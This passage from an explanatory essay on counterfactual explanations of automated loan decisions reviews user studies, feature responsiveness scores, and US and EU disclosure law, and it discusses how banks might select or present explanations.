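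These differences are large, and the paper gives p-values below 0.0001 for the added reason. But the test seems to treat all 240 choices for each outcome as independent, though the same 15 people made them. The preference for a reason also doesn't show that the reason was right. The study didn't include a version that named a feature at random, which might have done just as well. The good semifactuals also made larger changes than the bad ones, such as raising the instalments from 1% of income to 4% instead of 2.5%. Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense that another factor is involved, but participants could instead have preferred the larger change.

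Neither study tested whether participants understood the model any better, and the wording of the explanations makes it doubtful that they did. For example, Cora, a 57-year-old applicant who was refused a loan of $14,318, is told that the bank would have refused her even a loan of $1,397, "because your Age is 57". She can't tell whether she is too old or too young, or what age would have been acceptable. The method also doesn't check that her age is the reason, since it never changes her age to see whether the decision changes.

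A bank could easily add that check by keeping the smaller loan, entering other ages, and seeing whether the model approves her at any of them. If it doesn't, her age isn't enough to explain the refusal, perhaps because something else about her also rules out the loan. For Mr Jones's neighbour, the bank would keep the income of $90,000 and lower her debt until the model approves her, which happens at $10,000. It could then tell her, "Even on $90,000 we would refuse you, because you owe more than $10,000."

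## What recipients learn and what the law asks for

The studies of "even if" explanations measured which feedback people preferred. A stricter test is whether people who are given explanations can predict the model's decisions or get the results they want from it. A few researchers have run this test on models with thresholds and interactions.

### Feeding aliens

Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, invented a game in which prior knowledge could not help players. The player keeps a pack of aliens and feeds them up to six leaves from each of five plants. A decision tree determines how much the pack grows or shrinks. For the first experiment, the researchers trained the tree on data in which the pack grows faster with each leaf of plant 2, up to five leaves, but only if the aliens also get one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. The amounts of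 plants 4 and 5 are enabling conditions, like the debt limit in Model D.

Each player made 12 feeding choices. After every second choice, all players saw a summary of their last two choices and the results. About half also saw, for each choice, an alternative that would have worked better. Among the 39 players analysed, the packs of the 20 who saw these counterfactuals grew during the game, while none of the other 19 had a pack above the minimum size of two by the last round.

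The players then said which plants had mattered. Those who had seen counterfactuals classified 3.0 of the five plants correctly on average, and the others 1.9. Random answers would have given 2.5. The counterfactuals therefore helped players a great deal with feeding the aliens but gave them only a limited understanding of what the aliens needed. Each counterfactual was itself a better diet, so a player could do well by copying it without knowing which plants mattered.

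The second experiment dropped the condition on plant 5. Some players without counterfactuals now improved too, but players with them were clearly ahead from the fifth round on. The two groups were about equally good at naming the plants that mattered, although everyone who had seen counterfactuals named plant 2, compared with 57% of those who had not.

The same researchers changed the "and" to an "or" in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), so plant 2 now helped if the amount of either plant 4 or plant 5 was right. Of the 74 players, 40 saw the closest counterfactuals and 34 saw only counterfactuals that appeared in the tree's training data. The players who saw the closest ones had larger packs in the last two rounds, but only the other group was reliably better than chance at naming the plants that mattered. The difference between the groups on this question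 could have been due to chance. It seems that people can get better at controlling a model without getting better at saying what it depends on, which is another reason to treat recourse and understanding separately.

The players said which plants mattered, but no question tested whether they knew how many leaves it took or which plants worked only together, which is what White and d'Avila Garcez care about most. The players also had a big advantage over Mr Jones, because they saw up to 12 counterfactuals for different diets and could try things out in between. Counterfactuals for several starting points can reveal a condition that a single one hides. Kuhl and colleagues think the practice mattered. They contrast their results with an earlier experiment by Lim and colleagues, in which people who studied a series of what-if explanations of an abstract system before taking a test did no better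 than people without explanations. A rejected loan applicant's situation is closer to that of Lim and colleagues' participants than to that of the players.

A third study, *For Better or Worse* (2023), used the game with 161 people to compare counterfactuals that lead to a better result with ones that lead to a worse result. Those that lead to a worse result could be useful for enabling conditions. Once Mr Jones has his loan under Model D, for example, the bank could tell him that it would have refused him with a debt of $10,001. But the people who saw only better results performed best, and they knew more about the system than those who saw only worse ones. People who saw a mixture outperformed those who saw only worse results or no explanation. Such warnings therefore seem to work better alongside counterfactuals with better results than in place of them.

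### Points against ranges

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment most relevant to Mr Jones. The researchers trained a random forest to approve or reject loan applications based on four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the loan term. They showed 252 people in the United States rejected applications with explanations. Half saw counterfactual points, such as an income of $854, and half saw ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013. The method that produced the ranges guaranteed approval for any application that fell inside all of them.

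Each person answered 12 questions, four of each of three types. In the first type, they chose which of three changes would be most likely to get an application approved. In the second, they made a prediction about a new application. In the third, they saw an approved application and chose which feature could lead to a rejection if it changed slightly, which is close to identifying an enabling condition.

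| Average result | Points | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 25 | 13.5 | 18.3 |
| Predictions rated "very likely", out of 4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

People who were given ranges did better on all three types of question. Presenting the explanation as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines made no reliable difference to people's understanding, though those with number lines finished in about six minutes, compared with eight for those who read sentences.

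People's descriptions of how they answered suggest why. Of the 125 who saw points, 45 said they judged how close an application was to the point, which is a poor guide when a model has thresholds. Of the 127 who saw ranges, 59 said they checked whether the values fell inside the ranges, and 42 mentioned something like "wiggle room".

The test's design partly explains the result. A range contains more information than a point, and VanNostrand and colleagues made the answer options by fitting an application to the explanation and then adjusting some of its values. People given ranges could therefore often read off the answer, while people given points had to guess. But someone who gets a letter about $35,000 has to guess too, so it is useful to know that people without training can read a set of ranges and can't work one out from a point. The experiment doesn't show how they would cope with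 20 ranges instead of four, or whether they wrongly assumed that any application outside the ranges would be rejected.

VanNostrand and colleagues also mention two related studies. Bove and colleagues found that people understood a loan model better after seeing several counterfactual points than after seeing one. Warren and colleagues found that people understood a system for judging drunk driving better when the counterfactuals changed categories than when they changed continuous quantities. The second finding would make sense if thresholds are the difficulty, since someone told that an MBA would have helped doesn't have to work out a threshold.

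### Reasons that lead nowhere

Many real applicants get neither points nor ranges. US lenders usually send a list of up to four features that counted against the applicant, and often choose them with SHAP or LIME. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, asked how often a change to one of the listed features could have led to approval. They define the responsiveness of feature *j* for an applicant *x* as

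$$\mu_j(x)=P\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approval}\mid a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

Here *f* is the model's decision, and *A*ⱼ(*x*) is the set of changes the applicant could make to feature *j* alone, together with any automatic side effects (another year of credit history also makes the applicant a year older). The score is the share of those changes that get the loan. It is 0 for a feature that nobody can change, such as age in a model that ignores credit history, and for a feature whose changes never get the loan on their own.

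Suppose Mr Jones could raise his income to any whole thousand from $33,000 to $42,000. Under Model B, he would get the loan at eight of these ten incomes, so income scores 0.8, while debt and the MBA score 0. If he could reach $52,000, income would score 0.9, so the score depends on what the bank thinks he can do. The scores are the same under Models A, C and D, because each score covers changes to only one feature. He can learn from them where to start, but he can't learn about Model C's second route or Model D's debt limit.

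Cheon and colleagues computed the scores on three public credit datasets, cutting numerical features into categories so that they could check every possible change. The table covers rejected applicants. The first column of figures shows how many could not have got approval by changing any single feature. The other two show how many would have received a list of four features, none of which could have led to approval if changed alone.

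| Data and model | No single feature could work | None on SHAP's list could | None on LIME's list could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 59% | 77% | 93% |
| Home equity, boosted trees | 75% | 82% | 93% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| German credit, boosted trees | 32% | 99% | 100% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 28% | 47% | 66% |
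| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 24% | 43% | 42% |

The first column of figures is needed to read the others fairly, because on the home equity data most of the useless lists went to people whom no single change would have helped. On the German data, most people did have a single change that would have worked, but SHAP almost never listed it. Removing features that nobody can change helped, but with logistic regression, 65% of SHAP's lists on the German data still included no feature that would have worked.

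Some applicants in the first column had no way to get approval. Others, between 7% and 37% of rejected applicants depending on the dataset and model, needed to change several features together. (The range includes random forests, which the table leaves out.) A list that names both income and debt might be correct for these applicants, but they couldn't tell from it that they had to change both.

Even a feature that works can mislead if the list doesn't say how much to change it. Cheon and colleagues repeated the test on the Give Me Some Credit data with the numerical features left as they were. One applicant was using 99% of her available credit. The boosted trees would have approved her if she had lowered this to below 50.4% or to between 65.1% and 67.7%, but not to a value between those two ranges. If she had aimed for 66% and gone further, to 55%, the model would have rejected her again.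 Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could have got the loan by earning at least $581 less. Only about 6% of the lists from SHAP or LIME included a feature that worked in the direction people would expect and kept working past a threshold.

Counterfactuals avoid the main fault here, because the changes they list work if the applicant makes exactly those changes and no others. But a true counterfactual can still be dangerous advice, as the 66% one could be for the applicant with the credit cards.

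### What lenders have to disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require lenders to give rejected applicants the specific principal reasons for the decision. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that these reasons need little detail. The official sample form includes reasons such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", but lenders need not state how a factor counted against the applicant. They can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. To find the reasons, the official commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who just passed, or among all applicants. Neither method involves working out what would have changed the decision.

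Telling Mr Jones only that he would have got the loan with an income of $35,000 probably meets this standard under both Model B and Model D. Income is the reason for his refusal in both cases, and the bank even gives an amount. His debt was within Model D's limit and didn't count against him, so the bank seems to have no duty to mention it. American law therefore doesn't address either of White and d'Avila Garcez's complaints about the letter.

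A counterfactual could still break the rule with a different model, because lenders must not leave out a principal reason. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, describe a 65-year-old whose loan application fails mainly because of his age. The bank tells him that he would have got the loan with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more annual income. This is true and he can act on it, but it leaves out his age.

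European law requires more. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to an automated decision has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), after a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. But the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

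That sounds very much like a counterfactual explanation, and for Model B the letter comes close. It would be safer if the bank added that no lower income would have been enough and that it used none of his other data. For Model D, the letter alone probably falls short, because the model also uses Mr Jones's debt, and he can't learn this from a sentence about his income. The Court's phrase "to what extent" also fits a range better than a single point. These are readings of a general standard, and a national court would have to apply it to the facts.

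Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The bare letter fails the first requirement under either model, because Mr Jones doesn't learn whether a loan officer could have overruled the score. Income is plainly a main element, but it is an open question whether a debt limit he already meets is one too. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this article applies from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems in November 2025, so later amendments may have changed that date.

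Wachter and colleagues proposed a stronger duty, which would treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant made the changes, the bank would have to lend, even if it had since replaced its model. A bank under this duty would have its own reason to state enabling conditions, because otherwise it might have to lend to Mr Jones at $35,000 after he had borrowed another $4,000.

### How much should the bank show?

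Barocas and colleagues argue that whoever picks the features in an explanation gains a new kind of power over the person who receives it. The bank decides which of several true counterfactuals to send, and nothing forces it to pick the one that suits the applicant. It might describe the changes that would qualify her for the loan with the interest rate most profitable to the bank, and leave out the changes that would get her a cheaper one.

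The omissions can hurt applicants even when the bank means well. In another of their examples, a woman learns that she needs a higher income and less debt. Nobody tells her to stay in her current job, so she moves to a better-paid one. The model then rejects her because the move reset her length of employment, which it also uses.

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that telling applicants what to change shifts responsibility onto them. They compare giving such advice to a landlord, whose building burned because it broke the fire code, telling the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had lined their walls with fountains. They would prefer explanations to be designed for understanding rather than recourse.

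The first of two good arguments on the other side is that full disclosure can give readers more than they can take in. Barocas and colleagues accept that some people who saw a complete model would be overwhelmed and prefer a counterfactual. This is a real concern for learned models, since the proofs for tree ensembles needed about eight enabling conditions on average, twice the number of features in the experiment with ranges.

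The other argument is secrecy. A bank that gives out many counterfactuals, or lets people test changes freely, may reveal enough for a competitor to rebuild the model or for applicants to game it. The strength of this argument depends on the model. Under Model B, the letter about $35,000 already reveals the whole rule for who gets a loan, and under Model D the bank would have to add one number. With a large ensemble, the bank has much more to keep secret, but the ranges around a single applicant also reveal much less of the model. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court did not accept trade secrets as an automatic ground for refusal. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

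Barocas and colleagues want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate their explanations. That would help Mr Jones a little, because he could tell whether the search had ruled out smaller changes, but it wouldn't reveal the debt limit. They also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interests, like the one lawyers have towards their clients.

### Letting applicants explore

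The bank could let the applicant try out changes himself instead of choosing them for him. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* proposes an interface for this called Feature Space Navigator. It has a slider for each feature, coloured at every position by the score the model would give if the other features stayed the same. Each slider therefore shows the individual curve for its feature. When the user moves one slider, the program recomputes the colours on all the others. With 20 features and 100 positions on each slider, a move takes about 2,000 queries, which is quick for most credit models.

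In the thesis's example, an applicant whom the model rates as a bad credit risk first asks for a smaller loan. Her score improves, but not enough, so she then changes the length of the loan, and the model rates her as a good risk. She has found a combination without anyone having to guess which changes would be easiest for her.

Under Model D, the tool would work well for Mr Jones, but he has to know to look at the debt slider again after moving his income. At first the debt slider has the same colour everywhere. Once he moves his income to $35,000, it changes colour at $10,000 and he can see the limit. Under Model C, the MBA makes a visible difference only while his income slider is between $34,000 and $35,000, and he could easily drag it past that range. The bank that requires both $34,000 and a debt of at most $6,000 is harder still. Each slider starts out in a single colour, so the applicant,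 like a gradient search in a flat region, has no indication of which way to go.

Starting the sliders at a counterfactual would solve much of this. At an income of $34,000 and a debt of $6,000, both sliders would show their thresholds immediately. Barocas and colleagues mention combining the two methods in this way, with several counterfactuals as starting points. For Model C, one of these could be an income of $34,000 with an MBA, where Mr Jones would see at once that he needs the degree at that income.

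The thesis doesn't include a user study, so it is unknown whether applicants would find the thresholds and interactions that the tool can show. According to the thesis, exploration would probably become tiring as the number of features grows, and the sliders allow combinations that make no sense in real life. A bank that wants to protect its model would also object to the tool displaying scores for any input the user tries.
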